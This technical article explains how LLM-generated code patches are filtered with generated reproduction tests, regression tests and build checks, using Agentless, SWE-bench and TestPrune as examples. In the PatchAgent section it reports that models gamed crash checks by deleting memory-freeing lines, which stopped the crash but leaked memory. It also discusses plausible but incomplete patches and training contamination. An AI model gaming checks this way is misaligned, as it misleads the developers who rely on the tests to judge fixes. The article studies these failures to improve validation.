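# Filtering LLM-generated patches with generated tests and regression checks

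## Candidate patches, tests and the need for a filter

Automated issue repair means fixing a fault that someone has described in writing by changing the program's source code without a human programmer. Current systems do this with a large language model (LLM), a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and code and generates text from a prompt. The system reads the description, finds the relevant code and proposes a change. An LLM may well propose two different changes if given the same description twice, so designers commonly have it propose many and keep one. To choose, they rely heavily on tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result.

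A repository holds the files of a software project and the history of their changes. Users file issue reports, written in ordinary language on the project's website, to describe bugs or ask for new features. A patch is a small file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add. On GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects, a developer offers a patch in a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Candidate patches are the changes that a repair system proposes for an issue.

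### One bug, its fix and two tests

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, checks each new username against a regular expression, i.e. a pattern that describes which strings to allow. For years the pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. It permits letters, digits, underscores and the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`, with `^` marking the start of the name and `$` the end. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, pointed out a little-known quirk: in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a string. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended in an invisible newline. Grosse suggested the stricter marker `\Z`, and the developers adopted it. Their merged fix, the reference patch for this bug, changes one line in each of two validators:

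```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A pair of simple tests for this code could look as follows.

```python
def test_ordinary_name_is_accepted(self):       # regression test
    ASCIIUsernameValidator()("ada+news@example.com")

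def test_trailing_newline_is_rejected(self):    # reproduction test
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        ASCIIUsernameValidator()("ada\n")
```

The regression test checks that an ordinary name raises no error. It passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch. The reproduction test fails on the old code because the validator accepts the newline, and it should pass once the bug is fixed. Each test can pass or fail before the patch and pass or fail after it, so there are four possible transitions.

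| Transition | Before → after the patch | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | fails → passes | The patch changed the behaviour that the test checks. If the test captures the bug properly, this is evidence of a fix. |
| Pass-to-pass | passes → passes | The patch preserved the behaviour that the test checks. |
| Pass-to-fail | passes → fails | The patch broke something, or the old test had treated the buggy behaviour as correct. |
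| Fail-to-fail | fails → fails | For a reproduction test, the patch missed the bug or the test itself is faulty. For an old test that was already broken, very little. |

If a model proposes a pattern that ends in `\Z` but is missing the plus sign, the reproduction test goes from fail to pass, but the regression test goes from pass to fail, which is good reason to discard the patch. Another candidate might correct the ASCII validator but leave the Unicode one unchanged. Both tests would then give the same results as for the reference patch, even though half the bug remains. Researchers call a patch like this plausible, which means that it passes every test they ran on it, whether or not it is correct.

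### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

To measure how often a system makes such mistakes, researchers need many real bugs and an independent way to judge the patches. Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, including the Django username bug.

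In each task, the repair system receives the text of the issue and the repository from before the fix. The benchmark withholds the reference patch and the hidden tests, which consist of the developers' changes to the tests and two lists, one of tests that should go from fail to pass and one of tests that should pass throughout. The system can still run the tests that were already in the repository. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Its codebase has roughly 400,000 lines, and the reference patch changes about 15 of them.

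The evaluation program scores patches automatically. It restores the old code, installs it, adds the developers' tests, applies the candidate patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to repair its formatting, and gives it a zero if that fails too. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The program runs only the test files that the developers edited alongside their fix, so a patch that damages a distant part of the project can still get full marks.

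Two subsets appear often in the literature. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 more self-contained tasks, mostly functional bug fixes, which Jimenez and colleagues selected to make experiments cheaper. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that passed human review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three of them labelling each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task, so the figure probably overstates the problem, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledge. In one stark case, the issue is that a scikit-learn function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers chose in a discussion the repair system never sees, so a patch that simply made the argument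 work would fail.

Human review did not remove all such cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about a sixth of the whole set. The researchers also found that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-line fix shown above when given only the identifier of the Django username task. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on Verified.

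The flawed tests are arguably the more awkward problem for studying filters, because experiments commonly count a patch as correct when it passes the hidden tests. If a hidden test is too strict, a good patch is counted as wrong and a filter that kept it appears to have made a mistake. A bad patch can also pass hidden tests that are too weak, which gives the filter undeserved credit for keeping it. Both problems can distort the error rates measured on SWE-bench.

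### Why systems sample many patches

Sampling several patches helps because an LLM that usually fails to fix a bug may sometimes succeed. If each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20%, ten candidates include a correct patch about 89% of the time. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives this reason for having its repair pipeline generate multiple patches per issue.

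However, the system must submit a single patch. If it picks one of the ten at random, its chance of success is still 20%, so the extra sampling helps only if the system selects better than chance. In this example, selection could raise the chance of success from 20% to at most 89%. The limit is lower in practice because candidates are not independent. A model that misreads the issue report is likely to misread it in most of its attempts, and for some bugs it will never produce a correct patch.

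Better models have raised *p*. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench issues. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey that now extends to May 2026, cites a resolution rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, for systems built on Claude Fable 5. With a stronger model, selection helps less on easy bugs, because nearly any candidate will work. But even at that rate, about one issue in five goes unresolved, and a developer may not be able to tell which from the patch alone.

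### What older repair tools learned about passing tests

The problem of choosing among machine-generated patches is older than LLMs. Earlier "generate-and-validate" tools took as input a program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed because of the bug. GenProg, the best known, made random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. It then recombined the more successful versions until one passed every test or time ran out. The failing test helped the tool locate the faulty code and determine when to stop.

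Issue repair starts without the failing test that GenProg's users could take as given. Jiang and colleagues stress that even when the issue is a bug, the task does not assume that any existing test triggers it. This matches how projects work. In SWE-bench, the test that reveals the bug comes from the same pull request as the fix, so before the fix there is only someone's description of what went wrong. To get a failing test, a repair system must write one from that description, which it may misinterpret.

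Even with that advantage, researchers in the older field found that passing the tests was a poor guide to correctness. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg on buggy programs from an introductory C course. Each program had two independently developed sets of tests, and they gave GenProg one set and held back the other. GenProg's patches all passed the first set by construction, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-back tests. Passing the tests available during repair but failing elsewhere is called test overfitting. The programs were tiny (the instructor's own versions had at most 24 lines), so the exact figure should not be applied to large projects.

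In the comparison just described, the repair tool used tests that the course instructor had written from the assignment. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two test sets, so that machine-generated tests guided the repair, the patches did considerably worse on the held-back tests. Their generator, KLEE, derived its tests from the code of a model solution, whereas an LLM works from an issue report, so LLM-generated tests may not give the same result. Still, the finding suggests that where a test comes from can matter as much as how much code it exercises.

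In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches for large, real programs. Earlier work had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects, but their analysis found that it had produced a correct patch for only 2. This was partly because some of the test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code and ignored its output. The great majority of the patches that did pass proper tests amounted to deleting functionality, which is often enough to satisfy a test suite that barely exercises the deleted code.

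Qi and colleagues then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the corresponding bugs. It produced no patches. The stronger tests rejected bad patches but could not supply good ones that GenProg was unable to find. Any filter placed after an LLM has the same limit, because it can return nothing better than the best candidate it receives.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

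A filter errs either by letting a wrong patch through, a false accept, or by throwing a correct patch away, a false reject. The half-finished username patch above is a false accept for a filter that tests only the ASCII validator. A generated test that insisted on some particular wording of an error message would cause false rejects, for the same reason that the scikit-learn test does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter examines 100 candidate patches, of which 30 are correct:

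| | Filter accepts | Filter discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 24 | 6 (false rejects) | 30 |
| Wrong patches | 14 (false accepts) | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, here 24 of 38, or 63%. Recall is the share of correct patches that the filter accepts, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Adding more tests, or stricter ones, tends to reduce false accepts but increase false rejects, so raising precision usually lowers recall. A filter that accepts every patch has perfect recall but is useless because it removes no incorrect patches.

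Precision also depends on the candidates that go in. If the same filter, which accepts 80% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, is applied to the output of a weaker model with only 10 correct patches in 100, it will accept 8 correct patches and 18 wrong ones, and its precision will fall to 31%. Precision figures from experiments with different models are therefore not directly comparable unless we also know what share of the candidates were correct.

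These counts also don't translate directly into bugs fixed, because each bug has several candidates. If three of ten candidates for a bug are correct, discarding one of the three does no harm as long as another survives, but discarding the only correct candidate leaves the bug unfixed. A false accept does damage only if the system submits it, so the harm depends largely on how the system picks among the survivors.

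## How Agentless reduces forty candidates to one patch

Xia and colleagues released the repair pipeline Agentless in 2024. It contains a complete filter, and they measured what each part of the filter added. Most rival systems at the time were agents, in which the LLM decides which file to open or which command to run next. Agentless instead follows a fixed sequence in which it locates the faulty code, generates candidate patches, validates them and submits one. The LLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, does only the work assigned to it at each step.

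### Forty patches from four sets of locations

GPT-4o finds the code to change by narrowing the repository down to three files, then to particular classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit. Agentless runs the last step four times to get four sets of edit locations. For each set, it prompts the model with the code at those locations, plus ten lines on either side, to generate ten patches. The model writes the first patch by always choosing the most probable next piece of text (greedy decoding) and the other nine with some randomness. Each patch is a short search-and-replace edit.

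The division into four sets improves the results. Each set alone covered every place the reference patch changes in 48% to 50% of issues, while the four combined did so in 56%. Xia and colleagues tried three ways of generating 40 patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Taking all 40 from a single set of locations solved 88 issues, merging the four sets into one longer prompt solved 85, and taking ten patches from each set separately solved 96. Showing the model different parts of the code seems to be a simple way to make its candidates less alike.

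### Forty scripts, one reproduction test

Agentless also needs a test for the reported bug. It gives GPT-4o the issue report and an example of the required format, and the model writes a self-contained script that prints one of three messages. For the Django username bug, the script might look like this:

```python
from django.contrib.auth.validators import ASCIIUsernameValidator
from django.core.exceptions import ValidationError

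def test_trailing_newline():
    try:
        ASCIIUsernameValidator()("ada\n")
        print("Issue reproduced")
    except ValidationError:
        print("Issue resolved")
    except Exception:
        print("Other issues")

test_trailing_newline()
```

The script should print "Issue reproduced" on the old code and "Issue resolved" after a successful fix. It should print "Other issues" if anything unexpected happens, so that an unrelated crash does not count as reproducing the bug.

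The model writes 40 such scripts for each issue. Agentless runs them on the original code and drops any that do not print "Issue reproduced". It then removes comments and extra spaces from the rest, standardises the test names, and uses the most common version as the reproduction test for all 40 patches.

Running the scripts on the old code is a weak check, though a sensible one and about the only one possible before a fix exists. Jiang and colleagues point out that it shows that a script fails, but not that it fails for the reported reason. A script that checks for the wrong behaviour can print "Issue reproduced" on the old code and still print it after a perfect fix.

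Xia and colleagues' example of a good test shows how easily this could happen. The test requires SQLFluff, a tool that checks the style of database queries, to output the exact sentence "Use 'COALESCE' instead of 'IFNULL'." Unless the issue report specifies that wording, the test will cause false rejects, as the scikit-learn test does.

### Filtering, then voting

Agentless first filters the patches with regression tests. It runs all the project's existing tests on the original code and notes which ones pass. Some of these may check the behaviour reported as wrong in the issue, so GPT-4o removes any test that a proper fix might have to change. Agentless then runs the remaining tests on all 40 patches and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.

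The filter keeps the patches that fail the fewest tests, so if every patch breaks at least one, those that break exactly one survive. A faulty test that fails for every candidate therefore eliminates none of them. But if GPT-4o overlooks an outdated test that fails only once the bug is fixed, the filter will favor patches that leave the bug unfixed.

On SWE-bench Lite, relying on GPT-4o to select the regression tests seems to have made little difference. Xia and colleagues report that Agentless would have solved 98 issues instead of 96 with the benchmark's own list of pass-to-pass tests, but SWE-bench's maintainers had asked them not to use it. Later work, such as *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), looks for better ways to select the tests.

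Next, Agentless runs the reproduction test on the surviving patches and keeps those for which the test prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, the test may be at fault, so Agentless ignores it and goes back to the patches that survived the regression tests.

Several patches usually remain, and Agentless chooses among them by majority vote, submitting the one that the model wrote most often. Copies of the same fix may differ in spacing or comments, so Agentless first parses the code before and after each patch into abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its layout. It then turns both trees back into code in a standard format, removes the documentation strings, and compares the two versions line by line. Patches that produce the same differences count as the same patch in the vote.

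For the username bug, this procedure would group a patch that writes the new pattern in double quotes with one that uses single quotes. A patch that begins the pattern with `\A` instead of `^` would stay separate, although the two markers mean the same thing in this pattern. Because voting groups patches by their code rather than their behaviour, correct patches can split the vote.

### A worked example

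Suppose that a model writes ten patches for an issue, and that after normalisation they fall into four groups:

| Group | Copies | Correct? | Regression failures | Reproduction test prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | No | 2 | (already removed) |
| B | 3 | No | 0 | "Issue reproduced" |
| C | 2 | Yes | 0 | "Issue resolved" |
| D | 1 | No | 0 | "Issue resolved" |

With voting alone, the system submits A, which has four copies. The regression tests remove A because it breaks two things that used to work, but B then wins with three copies. B is harmless but doesn't fix the bug, as can happen when a patch only changes a line near it. The reproduction test removes B. C then beats D by two votes to one, and the system submits C, which is correct.

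Patch D is a false accept. It does no harm here because C gets more votes, but the system would have submitted D if there had been two more copies of it. The tests and the vote therefore partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Voting alone works only if the model's most common answer is right. With the tests, a correct answer can win even when the model gives it only twice in ten attempts.

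### What each check added

To measure these effects, Xia and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing versions of the system with and without particular components. All versions used GPT-4o on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. At least one candidate patch was correct for 126 of those issues, so no selection method could have solved more.

| Selection method | Issues solved | Share of the 126 | Added cost per issue |
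|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting only | 77 | 61% | $0.00 |
| With regression tests | 81 | 64% | $0.01 |
| With regression tests and a reproduction test | 96 | 76% | $0.25 |
| Perfect selection | 126 | 100% | not applicable |

The reproduction tests account for 15 of the 19 additional issues solved. They are also relatively expensive, at $0.25 of the pipeline's total $0.70 per issue. Across the benchmark that comes to about $75, or $5 for each additional issue solved, compared with roughly 75 cents for each one gained through regression tests. These figures include only model fees, not the computing time needed to run a project's tests on 40 patches, which can be considerable for a large project.

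The reported gains are only a rough measure of how much each kind of test contributes. A difference of four issues in 300 could be partly luck. Xia and colleagues also added the checks in a fixed order and did not report a version with reproduction tests but no regression tests. If both kinds of test would have removed the same wrong patch, its removal is counted as a gain from the regression tests because they were added first.

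Even with both checks, Agentless failed to submit a correct patch for 30 of the issues where it had generated one. Generating more patches did not close this gap. Agentless solved 80 issues with four patches per issue, one from each set of locations, and 96 with around 40, after which the number levelled off. Xia and colleagues attribute the plateau to the vote, since a patch that first appears late rarely has enough copies to win.

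Simple arithmetic shows why the plateau is hard to avoid. Let *q* be the probability that the model writes a particular patch on any one attempt. As the number of attempts grows, each patch's share of the candidates approaches its *q*, so the patch with the highest *q* among those that pass the tests wins the vote. More attempts make this result more certain without making the winning patch more likely to be correct. For example, if a correct patch has *q* = 2% and a wrong one that passes the same tests has *q* = 10%, the correct patch has about a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 40 independent attempts. That chance approaches 100% with more attempts, but the correct patch will still almost always lose the vote unless a better test removes the wrong one.

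### Why faulty tests still help

The reproduction tests behind most of the improvement were surprisingly poor. Agentless found a script that printed "Issue reproduced" on the original code for 213 of the 300 issues. Xia and colleagues then applied the reference patches, only to assess the tests, and just 94 of the 213 scripts printed "Issue resolved". The other 119 did not print it even with the developers' own fix in place. The remaining 87 issues had no usable script, so Agentless chose their patches using only the regression tests and the vote.

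Sampling more test scripts per issue helped Agentless only slightly. When GPT-4o wrote one script per issue, 100 issues had a test, and Agentless solved 90 issues overall. With 40 scripts per issue, the number of tests more than doubled, but the number that accepted the reference patch hardly grew after the first five scripts, and Agentless solved only 96 issues.

Xia and colleagues blame this partly on issue reports that contain too little information to write a proper test. In their review of the benchmark, they judged that 10% of the issues lacked critical information and another 5% proposed a misleading solution. That is at most 45 issues, far fewer than the 119 faulty tests, so GPT-4o presumably misunderstood many reports that were clear enough, or understood them and wrote the script badly.

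A check that is wrong more often than right can still improve the results, largely because of the fallback rule. Suppose the reproduction test in the worked example is faulty and prints "Issue reproduced" for every patch. No patch passes, so Agentless ignores the test and submits B, as it would have done with no test. If the test is too lenient and accepts B as well as C and D, Agentless again submits B. In both cases the faulty test wastes 25 cents but doesn't change which patch is submitted, while a good test turns a failure into a success.

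A test does real harm only when it rejects a correct patch that would have won the vote and passes at least one wrong patch. Suppose C has five copies instead of two, and the test requires an error message that only D happens to produce. The system would have submitted C without the test, but now it submits D. The fallback rule doesn't apply because one patch passed. Researchers call a test toxic when it passes wrong patches and fails correct ones.

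The published totals do not show how often this happened. We can infer only that reproduction tests gained 15 more issues than they lost. The net gain could well be smaller with a stronger model. If the correct patch already has the most copies for most issues, there are fewer wrong selections for a test to fix and more chances for it to reject a correct patch that would have been selected.

The test can also share the patches' mistakes, because the same model writes both from the same issue report. A model that overlooked Django's Unicode validator could easily produce both the half-finished username patch and the script shown above, which would approve that patch.

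The figure of 94 may overstate the number of good tests, because accepting the reference patch is only a minimum requirement, and a test that meets it can also accept many wrong patches. Recent results suggest that the difference is large. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, uses 82,579 candidate patches from coding agents to check whether tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The best configuration produced tests that went from fail to pass with the reference patch on 59.29% of tasks, but the tests also accepted the correct candidates and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21% of tasks.

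Reproduction tests probably work best when the issue report includes code that triggers the bug, since the model can build its script around that code. Xia and colleagues compared several systems on 249 Lite issues, after removing those whose descriptions were unclear, misleading or gave away the fix. Most of the other systems did worse on issues with a runnable example, but Agentless still did well, as did MentatBot, a commercial tool that also has a separate test-writing step. This fits the explanation, but the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tests.

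### The pipeline since 2024

All of the Agentless results above are from 2024 and used a model that is now far behind the best. Agentless with GPT-4o solved 194 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (38.8%), while SWE-agent, a well-known agent, solved 23.2% with the same model. At the time, this was a strong argument for a fixed sequence of steps, and OpenAI chose Agentless to demonstrate the coding abilities of GPT-4o and its successor o1.

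Scores have since risen mostly because the models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that a deliberately minimal agent called mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8% on Verified with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in a table it compiled from company documents in June. Leading models have seen some of the Verified answers in training, so the rise from 38.8% to 95.0% is not a reliable measure of progress.

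The newer SWE-Bench Pro also has problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The best score is 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so if that estimate is right, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken but counted as solved. Some of the broken tasks have hidden tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

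In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the pipeline but used a better model, which they trained both to fix bugs and to write tests. It produced 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, as Agentless does, but they scored each patch on all the usable tests instead of choosing one. The system solved 48.0% of Verified issues with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Test-based selection consistently beat majority voting. The better model and different scoring rule raised the results, but they didn't remove the gap that Xia and colleagues found between the patches selected and a perfect choice among the same patches.

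Agentless is now uncommon in new research. Jiang and colleagues list models trained specifically for issue repair and the system each one ran in. Several of those released up to June 2025 used Agentless, but none of the 13 from 2026 did. Most ran inside agents such as OpenHands or SWE-agent.

Researchers still build fixed pipelines, and the survey includes new ones from as late as May 2026. Jiang and colleagues recommend them for tight budgets and weaker models, because the designer can limit how often the system calls the LLM. Agentless, for example, solved more issues than MASAI, an agent built on the same model, at about a third of the cost.

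Some agent systems also use both kinds of test. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system in which one agent edits the code while another writes reproduction tests and selects regression tests. The second agent runs both on each new patch and sends a summary of the results to the first. If a test fails, the first agent makes another attempt at the patch, whereas in Agentless a failed test can only remove a patch from the list.

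## Build checks and regression tests

Before a filter can run any tests, the candidate patch has to apply to the code, and the patched program has to parse and, in compiled languages, build. These checks take much less time than a full test run and rarely discard a correct patch, because a patch can't fix a bug if the program doesn't build. Passing them is weak evidence that a patch works, so the tests have to do most of the filtering.

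### Applying, parsing and building

A patch applies if the lines it removes and the unchanged lines around them match the file. Models often get this wrong because the standard patch format requires exact line numbers and word-for-word copies of the surrounding code. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for generated tests built on SWE-bench, reports that only 48% of the changes GPT-4 wrote in this format were usable, even with lenient matching.

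A patch that doesn't apply may still be based on the right idea, so discarding it can be a false reject. Designers try to avoid this. Agentless, for example, uses search-and-replace edits, which need no line numbers. *PatchAgent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues) describes a repair tool for C and C++ that finds the code most similar to the lines in the patch and corrects the patch to match.

Parsing catches errors such as a missing bracket, but in Python it catches little else. Suppose a candidate for the username bug calls `re.fullmacth` instead of `re.fullmatch`. Python loads the file normally and raises an error only when something runs that line. A Java compiler would reject a misspelled method name or an argument of the wrong type. Build checks therefore matter more in compiled languages, where they cover code that no test runs.

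Build checks matter most when the model performs poorly on the codebase. For *LLVM-Bench*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 423 issues from LLVM, a compiler project of about 53 million lines, mostly in C and C++. They ran three agents on these issues, each with four models, none of them among the strongest available. On average, 37.0% of issues got a patch that applied, 22.4% got one that also built, and 6.2% got one that resolved the issue. Among patches that applied, discarding those that didn't build would have raised the share of correct patches from about 17% to 28% without losing any correct ones.

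Tian and colleagues used such a filter in a larger selection system. They pooled the agents' 12 patches for each issue, dropped those that failed to apply or build, removed duplicates and had a model choose from the rest. The system resolved 22.0% of the issues, compared with 7.3% for a random choice among the 12 and 10.9% for the best single agent. The model's choice probably accounts for some of that gain.

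A build check removes far fewer patches when nearly all of them compile. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a study of LLM-written security patches for Java, 86.8% of the patches compiled but only 24.8% were fully correct. Discarding the ones that didn't compile would have raised the share of correct patches only from 25% to 29%. Of the patches for missing input validation, 95% compiled but none fixed the vulnerability.

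It is also easy to write a useless patch that compiles. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns against using the compile rate to measure repair quality, partly because a patch that changes nothing will compile if the original code did. A patch that deletes the troublesome code often compiles too.

### Build, replay and test in vulnerability repair

Security repair usually begins with an input that crashes the program. Fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, find many of these crashes. Running the patched program on the same input serves the same purpose as a reproduction test, without requiring a model to write one.

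PatchAgent applies each patch, checks it for syntax errors, replays the crashing input and runs the project's functional tests. The replay uses a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. Yu and colleagues report that PatchAgent found a plausible patch for 92.13% of 178 real vulnerabilities.

PatchAgent also rejects any patch that introduces a new memory leak. The check is needed because models found a shortcut for bugs in which a program frees a block of memory and then uses it again. They deleted the line that frees the memory, which stops the crash but leaves the program holding memory it no longer needs.

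Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge followed much the same sequence. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems searched for and patched vulnerabilities in C and Java projects for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven. Every system built the patched program and replayed a crashing input, and six also ran the project's tests. Most systems used only some of the known crashing inputs while revising a patch. They tried more before submitting it, because a patch may stop one crash but miss another with the same cause.

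Replaying an input once isn't always enough to test a patch. One bug in the Linux component systemd caused a crash only on the second execution, so a patch that did nothing would have passed a single replay. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default.

Builds can also take much of the available time. Zhang and colleagues report build times from 16 seconds to just over eight minutes, so building 40 candidates one after another could take more than five hours. One team's agent could fix a bug in Wireshark, a network analysis program, when tested separately. In the contest, the build used up most of the 30 minutes allowed for each bug, and the team's system failed to patch the Wireshark bug.

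Reusing work from earlier builds saves time. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes the system that repaired the most vulnerabilities in the final. Saving compiled files cut build times by 55% on average for the C projects where it worked, and sharing downloaded libraries cut them by 66% for Java projects. The organisers rejected 11 of the 42 patches PatchIsland submitted, although its validation included all three steps.

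### When a correct patch breaks an old test

Issue repair rarely starts with a crashing input, so the filter depends more on the project's existing tests. Some of those tests may be wrong. Suppose Django's developers had once written this test for the username validator:

```python
def test_pattern_text(self):
    self.assertEqual(ASCIIUsernameValidator().regex.pattern,
                     r'^[\w.@+-]+$')
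```

One test passes on the old code and fails after the reference patch, which changes the pattern. A filter that rejected any patch that breaks a test would discard the reference patch, the developers' own fix, and keep a candidate that only adds a comment.

Mündler and colleagues measured how often existing tests fail after a correct fix, using 1,983 SWE-bench tasks. An average of 116.7 tests per task passed both before and after the reference patch, while 1.5 went from pass to fail. A filter that rejects any patch that breaks a passing test would discard the reference patch in every task with at least one such failure.

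It's unclear from the average how many tasks have tests that go from pass to fail. One task accounts for 607 of these failures, about a fifth of the benchmark's total, so the typical task may well have none. Some of the failures could also be random. But developers do often revise old tests when they fix something. In the benchmark, 28% of test changes modify existing test functions, though not always because the old assertion was wrong.

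In the username example, Agentless's fewest-failures rule would keep the candidate that only adds a comment and discard the fix. Agentless also has the model remove outdated tests beforehand, which addresses the problem directly, but the model has to predict the effects of a fix it hasn't yet seen. If it removes too many tests, real regressions go unnoticed.

A third approach is to measure which lines of code each test runs (its coverage) and keep only the tests that run the code a fix will probably change. This removes irrelevant tests, whose failures are mostly noise, but it does not identify outdated ones. Outdated tests are probably more common among those that remain, since a test has to run the buggy code to assert its behaviour. A coverage-based filter therefore still needs either a tolerant rule, such as keeping the patches that fail the fewest tests, or a model to judge which tests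 to drop.

### How TestPrune selects tests

TestPrune, the tool presented in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, uses coverage to reduce a project's thousands of tests to about nine. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM reads the issue report and the structure of the repository, picks out the relevant files, and then names suspicious functions within them.
2. The LLM chooses ten test files that are likely to exercise those functions. To help it choose, the prompt lists the modules that each test file imports.
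3. TestPrune runs the tests in these files and records which lines of the suspicious functions each passing test covers. If no test covers any of them, it asks the model for more files.
4. A greedy algorithm selects the test that covers the most lines, crosses those lines off, and then selects the test that covers the most of what remains. It stops when no test adds anything.

Finding the smallest possible set of tests is computationally hard, so the algorithm settles for a good one. Suppose that a suspicious function has eight lines and that four tests run parts of it:

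| Test | Lines it runs | New lines in round 1 | New lines in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 (selected) | not applicable |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 | 2 (selected) |
| D | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 1 |

TestPrune selects A first and then C. B runs as many lines as C, but A already covers all of B's lines. No test runs line 8, so a patch that breaks only that line will pass no matter how many tests the filter keeps.

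Dropping B is risky because two tests can run the same lines but check different things. For example, tests of valid usernames all run the same validation code, whether or not the name contains a plus sign. TestPrune reduces this risk by keeping all the tied tests if there are three or fewer, and asking the LLM to choose among them if there are more. If the LLM leaves out the test with the plus sign, a candidate patch whose pattern is missing that character will pass.

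Chen and colleagues tested their tool on SWE-bench Lite and Verified. The full test suites contain 9,012 and 11,769 tests on average, so using nine tests cuts the number by a factor of more than 1,000. Average running time fell from 23 minutes 49 seconds to 52 seconds. At that rate, testing 40 candidates one after another would take about 35 minutes instead of 16 hours.

A selected test counted as relevant if it ran a function changed by the reference patch. The selection's precision, the share of selected tests that were relevant, was 0.63. Agentless's own selection was larger, averaging 79.5 tests, but its precision was only 0.28.

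The second measure, coverage recall, is the share of lines covered by the full suite's relevant tests that the selected tests also cover. TestPrune averaged 0.71, slightly above Agentless's 0.66. TestPrune's median was 0.98, so it misses almost none of these lines in at least half the cases, but the much lower average means it must miss most of them in some others. This could happen if the model names the wrong functions at the start, since every later step depends on them.

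The effect on the number of issues solved was smaller than these figures might suggest:

| System, model and benchmark | Original system | With TestPrune's regression tests | With Otter's reproduction tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-4o, Lite (300 issues) | 96 | 99 | 105 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o, Verified (500) | 194 | 202 | 219 |
| Agentless, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lite | 122 | 127 | 135 |
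| Agentless, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verified | 254 | 260 | 278 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4, Lite | 170 | 186 | not tested |
| Trae Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verified | 325 | 351 | not tested |

Chen and colleagues report relative gains of 9.4% to 12.9% for Agentless, but only when the system also uses reproduction tests written by another tool, Otter. Changing only the regression tests solved three to eight more issues, a relative gain of 2.4% to 4.1%. This fits the earlier finding that regression tests contributed little to Agentless's results. TestPrune's main benefit for a pipeline like this is arguably the time it saves.

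The two agents at the bottom of the table gained more. Neither had a dedicated regression-testing step in these experiments, so the comparison partly shows the effect of having designated tests at all. The agents could also revise a patch after a test failed. In one case, Trae Agent's first patch broke the handling of an empty directory, and a failing regression test led it to a correct fix.

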